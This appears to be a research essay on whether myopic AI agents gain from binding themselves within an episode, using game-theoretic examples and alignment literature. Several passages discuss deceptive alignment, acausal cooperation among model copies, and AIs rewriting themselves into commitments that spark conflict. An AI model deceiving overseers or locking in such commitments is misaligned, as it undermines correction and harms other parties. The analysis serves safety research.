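# Precommitment by short-horizon AI agents within a single episode

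## Why a short horizon was thought to remove the reason to precommit

An agent precommits, or binds itself, when it removes or penalises some of its own later options before another party replies. For example, an AI purchasing agent must buy a machine part by this evening, and its company rewards it only for today's deal. The part is worth 100 to the company and costs the seller 60 to make. The seller will name one price, in whole units, and the agent will accept or refuse it. Before the seller names a price, the agent can lock a maximum of 70 into the company's payment system. The seller can see the lock, and nobody can lift it before tomorrow.

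Backward induction shows what the lock is worth. It solves a game from the last move back, assuming each player makes its best choice at every point. Without the lock, the agent will accept any price below 100 at its last move, since a small gain beats no deal. The seller can work this out, so it asks for 99 and the agent gains 1. With the lock, the seller cannot get more than 70, and 70 still beats no sale, so it asks for 70 and the agent gains 30. The value of commitment is the agent's payoff when it can bind itself first minus its payoff when it cannot, which here is 29. If the agent had merely announced that it would never pay more than 70, the seller could still have asked for 99, because the announcement would have been cheap talk, which binds nobody and does not itself change any payoff.

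The seller in this story is the counterparty, the price it names is the reply, and the payment system is the binding device. The day's negotiation is the episode, the stretch of interaction over which the agent's rewards add up. The agent's horizon, the last moment whose rewards it takes into account, is this evening. Researchers call an agent with a short horizon myopic, and the word covers at least two conditions. An agent with step-level myopia cares only about the reward of the next step. An agent with episode-level myopia, such as the purchasing agent, cares about all the rewards within the current episode and none after it.

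In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user, from the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training punishes a model for failing to optimise. A developer can call each day an episode but still, by choosing a poor training method, push the agent to give up reward today for reward tomorrow. In the purchasing case the two kinds of episode coincide by assumption, and the agent does not care about anything that happens after this evening.

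### The commitment-race argument

Whether a short-horizon agent would bind itself matters because of a worry about commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before the other does, so both bind too early. Daniel Kokotajlo set out this worry in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents he called consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their situation came about.

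1. A consequentialist yields to a credible commitment once it has learned of it. If refusing would cost more than yielding, it yields, even when the other party created that choice by a threat. Kokotajlo's word for this is "cowards".
2. A consequentialist also makes threats of its own whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. In this respect such agents are "bullies".
3. When two of them meet, the one that commits first therefore does better. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash.
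4. So each has a reason to commit as early as it can.
5. An agent that commits early knows little about the other side, and commitments made in ignorance can clash. Both drivers may throw out their wheels at the same moment.

"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn things rather than to clock time, since a consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses. An agent that can work out another's commitment in advance may give way to it long before the two meet. Kokotajlo's example spans years for this reason. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One might count any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These two formulas for dividing the gains from a deal can recommend different splits. Many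 years later the AIs meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

The purchasing agent faces a much milder version of the same danger. If the seller had locked in a minimum price of 80 while the agent was locking in its maximum of 70, there would be no deal, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have left both better off.

Kokotajlo argued that even a clever agent could make a disastrous commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it has done the thinking that would show it a better one. Each agent gains by not waiting, even though agents as a group would gain from learning more first. He granted that reputation usually keeps such behaviour in check, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, but he doubted that it would work as well for AIs that can commit themselves by rewriting their own code. He described his claims as "weakly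 held" and was not certain that the problem was a big one. Researchers are still working on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, proposes changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off, and warns that AIs, or the humans working with them, might lock in commitments that rule such changes out.

### Myopia as a remedy

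The two AIs in Kokotajlo's example bind themselves years before their commitments matter. An agent whose horizon ends this evening has no use for a commitment that would only benefit it in ten years, so it is natural to hope that short horizons would prevent commitment races. This hope draws mostly on work on other problems, especially deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later.

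Abram Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) gives the most general reason. Demski wrote that strategies spanning several episodes bring no benefit in an episodic setting, so a learning algorithm has no incentive to find them even if it can. He also distinguished kinds of myopia using a function f(n, i), the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. Under "absolute myopia", which is step-level myopia, f(n, i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only one reward. Under "episodic myopia", which is episode-level myopia, f(n, i) is 1 when n and i fall within the same episode and 0 otherwise.

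The idea that deception sacrifices reward now for reward later comes from *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021). This suggests that a "time-limited" myopic agent would not engage in deception. The paper's toy case is a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger wanted agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive model does.

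They then found that even a short-sighted agent might hold back if the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. Holding back loses each agent 1 point, but the agent can take its own restraint as evidence that its predecessor also held back, which spares it a loss of 10 points. This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate cooperate because each can reason about how the other will reason.

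Xu and Hubinger suggested blocking such routes by giving agents a deliberately limited "dumb decision theory". This agent would always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. It would pretend to accept acausal deals and then try to renege, being "unable to precommit". It would be certain who and where it is. It would never treat what a past version of itself might have predicted as a reason to pay up, and it would never turn itself into another type of agent.

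One can argue from these points that myopia would prevent commitment races. A myopic agent does not give up anything now for a later benefit. Precommitting means giving up options now to get a better outcome later, so a myopic agent would not precommit, and a population of such agents would not enter a commitment race.

### Two meanings of "later"

The argument uses "later" in two senses. In the premise about myopia it has to mean after the agent's horizon, since myopia excludes nothing else, while in the premise about binding it means only after the binding. The difference hardly matters for an agent with step-level myopia, because everything beyond the next reward lies past its horizon. The purchasing agent would then have no reason to set the lock, because doing so earns nothing at that step. With episode-level myopia, the same agent counts this evening's deal in full, and the lock raises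 its gain from 1 to 30.

In Demski's weighting, every decision within an episode gives weight 1 to the same set of rewards, so an agent with episodic myopia plans within the episode just as a far-sighted agent would if there were no later rewards. Its myopia makes a difference only when its actions could affect rewards after the episode ends.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because the literature uses "myopia" both for caring only about the immediate reward and for caring only about the current episode. Xu and Hubinger defined time-limited myopia as a time discount rate of zero, by which they meant the factor that multiplies future rewards, so only the immediate reward counts. Read literally, that is step-level myopia. Yet the button in their example moves reward between episodes, and elsewhere in the post they write of time steps. One reader asked whether "episode" was the right word,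 and someone replied that it was. The reference page *Myopia* on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, uses both meanings in one paragraph. It describes the most extreme myopic agent as considering only immediate rewards, and a perfectly myopic AI as optimising only for the current query or task, though a task can take hundreds of steps and include a whole negotiation.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) took up the project of a limited decision theory and describes time-limited myopia in another way, as planning within a fixed time horizon. This is much closer to episode-level myopia, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how long the horizon should be. The agent is useless if the horizon is too short and has room for deception if it is too long. Precommitment raises the same dilemma, because a horizon long enough for an agent to finish a negotiation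 is also long enough for it to profit from binding itself at the start.

The phrase "unable to precommit" does not support using a short horizon to prevent precommitment. Xu and Hubinger used it about acausal deals, in a list of properties they would like an agent to have, and they stated that the myopia on that list is distinct from the time-limited kind. A short horizon does not make an agent unable to precommit, so a designer would have to build in that inability separately. Xu and Hubinger also observed that causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, meets most of the list but fails its last item. An agent that follows this rule would modify itself wherever it expected to do better as a different kind of agent, and modifying itself in order to act differently later is a way of precommitting.

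An LCDT agent would have no reason to precommit, but it would also lose useful abilities. It chooses as if its act had no causal influence on any other agent's decision, or on its own future decisions. Such a purchasing agent would expect the same price from the seller with or without the lock, so it would see no point in locking. The length of the horizon plays no part in this result, since the agent would disregard its influence on the seller's reply even if the reply came one second later. It would see no point in haggling either. The post concedes that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", and proposes using such agents mainly to simulate other systems.

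*Myopia and Discounting*, by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2017), models short-sighted agents that "have no taste for commitment". They do not seek commitments that guard against their own future selves, such as putting savings out of reach, because their trouble is poor foresight rather than poor self-control. This finding does not support the remedy, because the purchasing agent wants the same thing this evening as it wants now and sets the lock to change what the seller does.

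A short-sighted agent can still want to precommit. Demski considered an agent that discounts the future and repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. If the encounters are far enough apart, the agent takes both boxes each time but wishes it would take only the closed box in future. Demski concluded that it "would happily bind its future actions" if it could.

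Two other remarks come nearer to the purchasing case. In *Non-myopia stories*, Lukas Berglund (2023) imagined an AI that cares only about the stamps it collects today. Someone offers it stamps today if it can credibly ensure payment tomorrow, so it takes steps to make sure the money will be there. Berglund used the story to show how a myopic system might come to influence the future, but the AI makes the credible arrangement only to get stamps today. In *Myopia Mythology*, Demski (2025) wrote that dangerously short-sighted agents will defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma "unless the iteration is quite fast". In that remark, whether the agent defects depends on how soon the other side responds relative to how far ahead the agent looks.

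The argument against the remedy is that an agent that cares only about the current episode still gains by binding itself if the counterparty learns of the binding and replies more favourably because of it, and the agent benefits from that reply before its horizon ends. The agent's indifference to later episodes gives it no reason to hold back, because the disadvantages and benefits of binding both fall within the same episode.

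## When binding pays: the timing of the reply and the size of the gain

An agent can gain by binding itself within an episode only if it does so before the counterparty replies. The reply must also benefit the agent before the agent's horizon ends.

### The timing condition

Suppose an agent and a supplier have a surplus of 10 to divide. If neither binds itself, they split it 5–5. But at step 2, the agent can pay 1 to sign a contract with a third party that binds it to demand 7. The supplier would reject anything less than 3 but prefers 3 to no deal, so it accepts at step 5. The money arrives at step 6, as it would have under the even split.

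An agent whose horizon ends at step 6 expects 5 if it does not bind itself and 7 − 1 = 6 if it does, so it binds itself and gains 1. An agent whose horizon ends at step 5 also loses 1 at step 2 if it binds itself, but it does not count the 7 or the 5, which arrive at step 6. It expects −1 with binding and 0 without, so it does not bind itself.

An agent may also discount, giving less weight to a reward the further away it is. Let δ be its discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. Let G be the extra payoff that the binding wins from the counterparty, C the cost of binding, and d the number of steps between paying the cost and receiving the payoff. If the payoff arrives inside the horizon, binding pays when

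δ^d × G > C.

If the payoff arrives after the horizon, the left side is zero, and the agent will not give up anything to bind itself. C includes only what the agent gives up within the horizon, and anything it gives up after the moment of binding is discounted for delay in the same way as the gain. In the example, G is 2, C is 1 and d is 4, so the agent binds itself if δ^4 is more than one half, which requires a discount factor δ above about 0.84.

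The agent must be much more patient to bind itself when the payoff is further away. With the same gain and cost, it needs a discount factor above 0.5 if the payoff comes one step after the binding, above 0.93 if it comes ten steps after, and above 0.993 if it comes a hundred steps after. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would bind itself for a payoff 68 steps away but not for one 69 steps away.

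Whether an agent gains from binding depends on when its reward arrives, so a reply from the counterparty before the horizon ends is not enough. The agent whose horizon ends at step 5 loses 1 even though the supplier accepts within that horizon. The reward need not arrive when the money does. If a developer credits the agent with the value of the deal as soon as the supplier signs, the reward comes at step 5, and the same agent gains from binding. Two agents with the same task and deadline could therefore differ in whether they have a reason to bind themselves, because their developers credit the deal at different times.

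An agent with step-level myopia gains from binding itself only if the reply and the payoff both come within the same step. This can happen in ordinary systems because developers decide what counts as a step. For example, a single step could be one call to a marketplace's software that submits a bid with a fixed ceiling, gets the seller's answer and completes the purchase. If the developer splits the call so that the agent sets the ceiling in one step and buys in a later one, the agent no longer has a reason to set the ceiling.

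The inequality assumes that both deals settle at the same time, but a binding can also delay or speed up a settlement. Suppose the even split would have settled at step 4, and the agent's hard demand delays the deal until step 6. An agent whose horizon ends at step 5 would lose the 5 it could have had as well as the 1 it spent. An agent that counts step 6 would still have to be more patient than before, because 7δ^4 − 1 exceeds 5δ^2 only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.94.

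Now suppose ordinary haggling would last until step 8 and the binding ends it at step 6. An agent with no discounting and no horizon still gains 1, but an agent whose horizon ends at step 6 gains 6, because without the binding it would not count the deal reached at step 8. A short horizon can therefore make binding more attractive, and an agent facing a deadline may value a binding mainly because it ends the haggling.

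The supplier's acceptance is also less certain than in the example. If a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, an agent that does not discount needs 7q − 1 to exceed 5, where q is the probability that the supplier accepts, so q must be above 6/7, or about 86%. A supplier with a longer horizon than the agent, expecting to meet many such agents, might refuse 3 now so that fewer of them try it later. The agent's short horizon does not prevent this, and the risk of refusal makes binding less attractive to the agent.

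### Costs that fall after the horizon

A horizon cuts off costs as well as benefits. Suppose that the contract in the example also costs 4 after the episode has ended, perhaps because the supplier resents the demand and raises its prices next month. Without discounting, the agent's choice depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Rewards the agent counts | Even split | Binding to a demand of 7 | Gain from binding |
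|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Up to step 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| All of them, including the later cost of 4 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Only the agent whose horizon ends at step 6 binds itself. Shortening an unlimited horizon to step 6 creates the incentive to bind, and shortening it again to step 5 removes that incentive. A developer who shortens an agent's horizon to stop it from binding itself could get the opposite result.

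Discounting can have a similar effect without a cut-off. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the gain of 2, four steps away, at about 1.31, which exceeds the loss of 1 from binding at step 2 by 0.31. If the later loss of 4 comes soon after the deal, the agent declines. If it comes 25 or more steps after the binding, the agent values it at less than 0.31 and binds itself.

A binding that brings a net gain of 1 within the episode and a loss of 4 after it is another version of Xu and Hubinger's button, which gives a reward now and a larger loss in the next episode. An agent with exactly the kind of myopia they wanted would press the button, and would make this binding for the same reason. The company that deploys the agent would then lose 4.

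The burden of carrying out a commitment can fall after an agent's horizon ends, and the agent then ignores it. EPFL's *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment* describes a three-day game from the work of a professor named Weber. On day 1, a teacher tells a student what he will do on day 3 and how committed he is to doing it. The student works on day 2 and shows the teacher the result, and the teacher acts on day 3. Weber uses the game to study degrees of commitment, but it also illustrates the effect of a short horizon. The teacher might care about the student's work but have promised something tedious for day 3, such as writing detailed comments. If his horizon ends on day 2, he counts the work and ignores the tedium, so he will readily commit to more than a teacher who also considers day 3.

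Kokotajlo's example has the opposite structure, because his two AIs bind themselves years before they could benefit. A short horizon makes an agent less likely to accept a binding whose benefits come late, and more likely to accept one whose costs do. Predicting which effect is stronger in a given setting requires knowing when the costs and benefits arrive.

### How much the first mover gains

The timing condition takes the gain G as given. Game theorists work out its size with leader–follower games, also called Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its best reply. Here the leader is the agent that binds itself, and the follower is the counterparty. The model requires that the leader cannot go back on its commitment and that the follower sees the commitment before moving (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*).

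The standard illustration is a game with two choices for each player. The leader chooses the row, the follower chooses the column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, because Up earns it 1 more than Down whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left and the leader gets 2. If the leader can first commit to Down, which it would never choose otherwise, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 3. Merely announcing Down would be cheap talk, because the leader would still prefer to switch to Up. Conitzer makes this point about a version of the game with slightly different payoffs.

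The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which fixes the probability of each action but not the action itself. Let p be the probability of Up. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right as long as p is below one half. The leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which rises towards 3.5 as p approaches one half. Conitzer's general method takes each reply the follower might make, finds the commitment that earns the leader most while keeping that reply the follower's best, and then picks the best of these commitments for the leader. In this game the leader can get at most 2 when the follower plays Left and 3.5 when it plays Right.

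Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also reaches 3.5 from the same payoffs, but mistakenly adds that a leader restricted to deterministic policies would capture none of the gain. Committing to Down with certainty raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which is two thirds of the gain. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, distinguish the value of pure commitment from the value of mixed commitment. Here these values are 1 and 1.5, measured as differences from the payoff without commitment.

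The distinction matters for AI agents because simple binding devices, such as a price ceiling or a deposit, usually fix one action. A mixed commitment needs a device that draws the action at random after the reply, with odds that the follower can check in advance. If the leader instead tossed a coin first and committed to the result, the follower would see the chosen row and reply to it. The leader would then get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to Down.

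Suppose an agent must give up 1 unit of payoff to bind itself in this game, and the game's payoffs arrive four steps later. A pure commitment is then never worthwhile, because it gains the agent at most 1 before discounting. A mixed commitment is worthwhile if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.90.

A mixed commitment is also more fragile. At exactly p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent between its two replies, and the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower happens to choose Right. Theorists usually assume it does, which makes the solution a "strong Stackelberg equilibrium". *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the leader's payoff in this solution the highest leader payoff and also defines a lowest leader payoff. In this game the assumption is harmless if the leader knows the follower's payoffs exactly, because the leader can choose p = 0.49 and get 3.49. But if the follower's payoff from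 Up and Left is really 1.1 and the leader believes it is 1, the follower prefers Left at p = 0.49. The leader then gets 1.49, less than the 2 it would have had without committing. The same error would not hurt a leader that had committed to Down.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that, in games of this type, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's equilibrium payoffs when both sides move at once. This holds for both Nash equilibria, where each strategy is a best reply to the other, and correlated equilibria, where the players follow recommendations from a shared source that neither gains by ignoring. An earlier version, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), states that the leader has a single equilibrium payoff in generic games, meaning those without coincidental ties, and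 an interval of equilibrium payoffs in other games.

The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. The proof does not depend on what happens after the game, so the result holds for an agent that cares only about the current episode, provided the whole game fits inside it. It assumes, however, that binding itself does not lower the leader's payoff and that the leader can commit to any mixed strategy.

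### Where the gain comes from, and how it varies with the horizon

Commitment can help a leader by selecting the equilibrium it likes best or by producing an outcome that is not an equilibrium. The two-by-two game has a non-equilibrium outcome, because Down would never be played without a commitment. In the split of 10, the agent's contract selects among existing equilibria. If both sides named their demands at the same moment, 7 and 3 would already be an equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing its demand alone, and so would 5 and 5. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows more generally that in two-player games without degenerate ties, if the best commitment is pure, then that commitment and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium.

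Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, studied how the gain from commitment changes with the players' patience. A stochastic game moves between several states, and the players' actions affect both their rewards and the next state. The researchers generated random games, usually with five states, and averaged over 1,000 of them at a time while varying the discount factor, which is higher for more patient players. For each game they compared what a leader could get by committing with what it could get by choosing its favourite correlated equilibrium. The advantage of committing shrank as the discount factor rose.

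They attribute this to threats becoming more powerful as the horizon lengthens. Patient players can punish each other later, which supports many outcomes that would otherwise require a player to bind itself. Later punishment matters less to players who care little about the future, so commitment adds more. The experiments included games with a discount factor of zero, in which every player cares only about the current step. Commitment can still help there because the leader commits before play begins, and both the reply and its payoff fall within the same step.

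This is some of the best evidence that commitment can be worthwhile even with short horizons, though the games don't exactly match the case of a myopic AI agent. Both players have the same discount factor, whereas a short-horizon agent may face a patient supplier. The leader also spends nothing to commit. *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, a shorter summary of the work by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, reports that most of the leader's gain came from being able to choose the equilibrium, especially at high discount factors. The comparison was with an equilibrium that shares the gains more evenly, which the players might have agreed on if neither could choose alone. Being able to choose remained valuable at every discount factor, so a longer horizon weakens the other motive for binding but leaves this one in place.

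The gain can also be very large in a very short game. Letchford and colleagues constructed a game that is effectively over after one round. The leader gets a tiny payoff ε without commitment and 1 − ε by committing to its other action. With ε at 0.01, commitment multiplies the leader's payoff by 99, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. The discount factor doesn't affect this result because there is no later round to discount.

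In a longer episode, the leader may also have to choose when to reveal what it will do. Letchford and colleagues give an example in which the follower can take 2 at the start, leaving the leader with 0, or continue. If it continues, it can then stop, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, or go on to a last stage where the leader decides whether the follower gets 3 or nothing. The leader commits to a lottery that gives the follower 3 with probability slightly above one half, and promises to disclose the result between the follower's two choices. The follower then goes on to the last stage only if it will get 3. It expects slightly more than 2 from this plan, so it continues at the start, and the leader expects slightly less than 1.

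If the leader discloses the result only at the last stage, the follower expects about 1.5 from going on, so it takes the 2 at the start. If the leader discloses the result before the start, the follower takes the 2 when the result is unfavorable to it and otherwise continues to the 3, so the leader gets nothing either way. All of these versions fit inside the same horizon. An agent can tell from the four dates whether a binding can produce a gain, but within those dates the leader's payoff can still depend on which of the follower's decisions come before the disclosure.

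Finding the best commitment can be hard in such games. For a one-shot game between two players, a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game. For stochastic games, Letchford and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard in most of the versions they considered, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This difficulty does not prevent short-horizon agents from binding themselves, because they need only a binding that satisfies the timing condition, even if it is not the best one.

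### When binding is worth nothing, or waiting is better

Commitment gains a player nothing in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Conitzer shows that the best mixed strategy to commit to is the one that guarantees the most against the worst possible reply, which the player would also use without commitment. In matching pennies, where the leader wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they do not, committing to a fair toss gives the leader an average of 0, the same as without commitment. Committing to heads is worse, because the follower will show tails. Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee does not cover an agent that can commit only to single actions, although such an agent can decline to bind itself.

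When the agent and the supplier divide a surplus of 10, both lose if they fail to agree, so the game is not zero-sum, even though every unit the agent gains in a deal comes from the supplier. The agent's demand of 7 works only because the supplier wants to avoid a breakdown. If an outside judge were certain to divide the surplus evenly whenever the talks broke down, the supplier would refuse 3 and wait for its 5, and the agent would gain nothing from the contract it had paid for.

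An agent also gains nothing by binding itself to an action if the counterparty's best reply is the same whatever the action is. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting regardless of what the other does, so an agent that commits to cooperating only invites the other to exploit it. Committing to a conditional rule can still work. Suppose the agent moves after its counterparty and binds itself in advance to cooperate if and only if the counterparty has cooperated. The counterparty then chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers to cooperate. This can help a short-horizon agent only if the episode is long enough to include the binding, the counterparty's move, the agent's own move and the payoff.

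In some games the leader gains from committing and the follower gains even more. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) compares the two roles in markets with two identical firms. Under certain conditions, including a unique symmetric equilibrium when the firms move simultaneously, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have if both had moved simultaneously.

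Competition over quantity, the textbook Stackelberg case, shows why each firm might want to commit first. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits first, it produces 6 and the other replies with 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

When firms set prices, the follower can earn more than the leader. Suppose each firm sells 8 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price, again with no costs. If they choose at the same time, both charge 8 and earn 64. If one commits first, it charges 12, its rival replies with 10, and the leader earns 72 while the follower earns 100. Binding still raises the leader's profit from 64 to 72, but each firm would rather let the other do it. In an earlier version of the paper, von Stengel (2003) suggested that it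 is difficult to explain who moves first in such markets because both firms want to follow.

An agent with a short horizon can wait only so long before committing. If a reply takes three steps and the payment one more, as in the split of 10, an agent whose horizon ends at step 6 has to bind itself by step 2. Two pricing agents with the same delays and horizon could each let step 2 pass in the hope of earning 100, and then neither would have a reason to commit. Both would earn 64, although either could have earned 72 by committing first.

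## Making the binding visible, credible and hard to undo

The contract in the split of 10 works only if the supplier knows about it, believes it will hold, and cannot gain by waiting for it to lapse. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that gave something up to bind itself can end up worse off than one that never tried.

### When the counterparty may not notice

Suppose the supplier notices the contract with probability q. If it does not notice, it expects the usual even split and holds out for 5. The agent must still demand 7, so the talks end without a deal. Binding is then worthwhile only if q is above 6/7, or about 86%. The same threshold applies to the risk that the supplier sees the demand and refuses it. At q = 0.9 the expected gain is 0.3, compared with 1 if the supplier is certain to notice. Even a free contract would need q above 5/7, because the agent loses a deal worth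 5 if the supplier does not notice the contract.

The two risks compound. If the supplier notices the contract 95% of the time and accepts 90% of the demands it knows to be binding, the agent gets a deal 85.5% of the time, slightly too rarely for the contract to be worthwhile.

An agent is safer binding itself where the counterparty cannot avoid finding out, for example on a marketplace that displays an agent's price ceiling next to its bid. The agent could instead add a clause that cancels the contract unless the supplier confirms having read it. An unnoticed contract would then lead back to the even split, and q would only have to exceed one half. But a supplier that understands the clause will never confirm, since it gets 5 by staying silent and 3 by confirming.

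Mixed commitments are harder to observe than commitments to a single action, because the counterparty has to learn the odds of each action. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) points out that in security games, where a defender randomises its protection, an attacker usually sees only a limited number of past deployments. An agent that draws once in a single episode gives the counterparty no past draws, so the counterparty can learn the odds only by inspecting the device that makes the draw.

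### When the counterparty allows for errors

The supplier above either sees the contract or overlooks it, and never considers that its information might be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a follower that allows for errors in what it observes, and found that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

The two-by-two game from the previous section shows why. In that game, committing to Down raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. Suppose the leader still moves first and cannot change its move, but the follower receives a report of the move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen Down, it will treat a report of Up as an error and play Right anyway. But then the leader would do better to choose Up, which gives it 4 against Right. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose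 Down. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays Up, the follower ignores the report and plays Left, and the leader gets 2, just as it would without commitment. The same reasoning applies if the report is wrong one time in a million.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for a game with the same incentives as the two-by-two game. If the report is wrong with probability ε:

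- the leader plays Down with probability 1 − ε;
- the follower always plays Right after a report of Down;
- the follower plays Right with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of Up.

With 1% errors, the leader plays Down 99% of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be a true report of Up or a false report of Down, so the follower is indifferent and willing to randomise. It plays Right about 49% of the time after such a report, which makes the leader indifferent between its two moves. The leader expects about 2.99, almost the full 3, and with 10% errors it expects about 2.88. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate. At 75% accuracy, the leader in the two-by-two game would still expect 2.5.

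Both equilibria exist when the noise is small, so the dispute is about which one players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to full commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, examined the noisy game under many evolutionary and learning dynamics and found that almost all of them allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage. This is a reason for caution about AI agents, because they acquire their strategies through training.

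Huck and Müller tested the question on people. They gave 120 economics students fixed roles as leaders or followers, and matched each with a new partner in each of five rounds so that nobody could build a reputation with a partner. One group saw the leader's move perfectly, another saw a report that was wrong 1% of the time, and a third saw a report that was wrong 10% of the time. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders chose the committing move in the first round and 19 of 20 in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra session with 10% errors and ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders chose it in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly trusted the report. When it indicated the committing move, they gave the reply the leader wanted in 196 of 212 cases.

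Bagwell's result therefore seems a poor predictor of how experienced people play this game. The leader keeps most of its advantage against a follower that takes reports literally, but can lose it to one that reasons carefully about errors in them. Whether an AI agent gains from binding itself may depend on which kind of counterparty it meets.

Noise also does less harm when the binding only selects among existing equilibria, as in the split of 10. If binding were free, the agent could demand 7 and the supplier 3 despite the noise. They could also settle on 5 and 5, since a supplier that distrusts all reports may ignore them. But the contract costs 1, so if the supplier were certain that the agent had bought it and conceded regardless of what it saw, the agent could save 1 by not buying it.

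A follower may also incur a cost to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of this kind brings equilibrium payoffs down to what they would be if the action were invisible. A follower that is already sure what the leader has done has no reason to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to keep to the committing move. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves this value when the follower can choose how much to invest in a more precise signal. An agent can avoid much of the difficulty by sending proof of its binding along with its demand, so that the counterparty doesn't have to look for it.

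### Devices and reputations

A counterparty must believe a commitment as well as see it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict describes two ways to make a threat credible. An agent can repeatedly make good on its claims, or it can remove the option of backing down or attach a penalty to it. A short horizon affects the first way, which relies on reputation, differently from the second, which relies on a commitment device.

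Suppose the agent meets a new supplier each day, and each day is a separate episode. It has no contract but announces that it will accept nothing below 7. The first n suppliers do not believe it and hold out for 5, and each time the agent refuses and gets nothing. After that, every supplier gives in and the agent gets 7 a day. Let D be the weight the agent gives to a reward one day later relative to the same reward today. Building the reputation beats taking 5 every day if

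7 × Dⁿ > 5.

If one refusal is enough, D must be above about 0.71. The threshold rises to about 0.89 if it takes three refusals and about 0.97 if it takes ten. An agent with episode-level myopia has a D of zero, so it takes the 5 on the first day. But the contract raises its payoff from 5 to 6 within the day, whatever D is. A very patient agent would prefer the reputation, because it saves the daily fee of 1.

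*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* describes Fudenberg and Levine's classic results on reputation as asymptotic. They concern what a leader can achieve in the limit, and an agent that counts only payoffs within the episode never gets near that limit. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, likewise list accurate monitoring and patient players among the requirements for reputation. An agent can still build a reputation for stubbornness during one long bargain, if the bargain and its payoff both fit within the episode.

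A short-horizon agent could also benefit from a reputation it did nothing to build. If suppliers have learned that a company's agents never lower their first demand, today's agent can get 7 without a contract. But if a supplier tests the agent by holding out for 5, the agent will accept, because the damage to the company's reputation affects later episodes. Unless something else prevents the agent from accepting, the reputation will not last long. Short-horizon agents therefore depend more on commitment devices than patient agents do.

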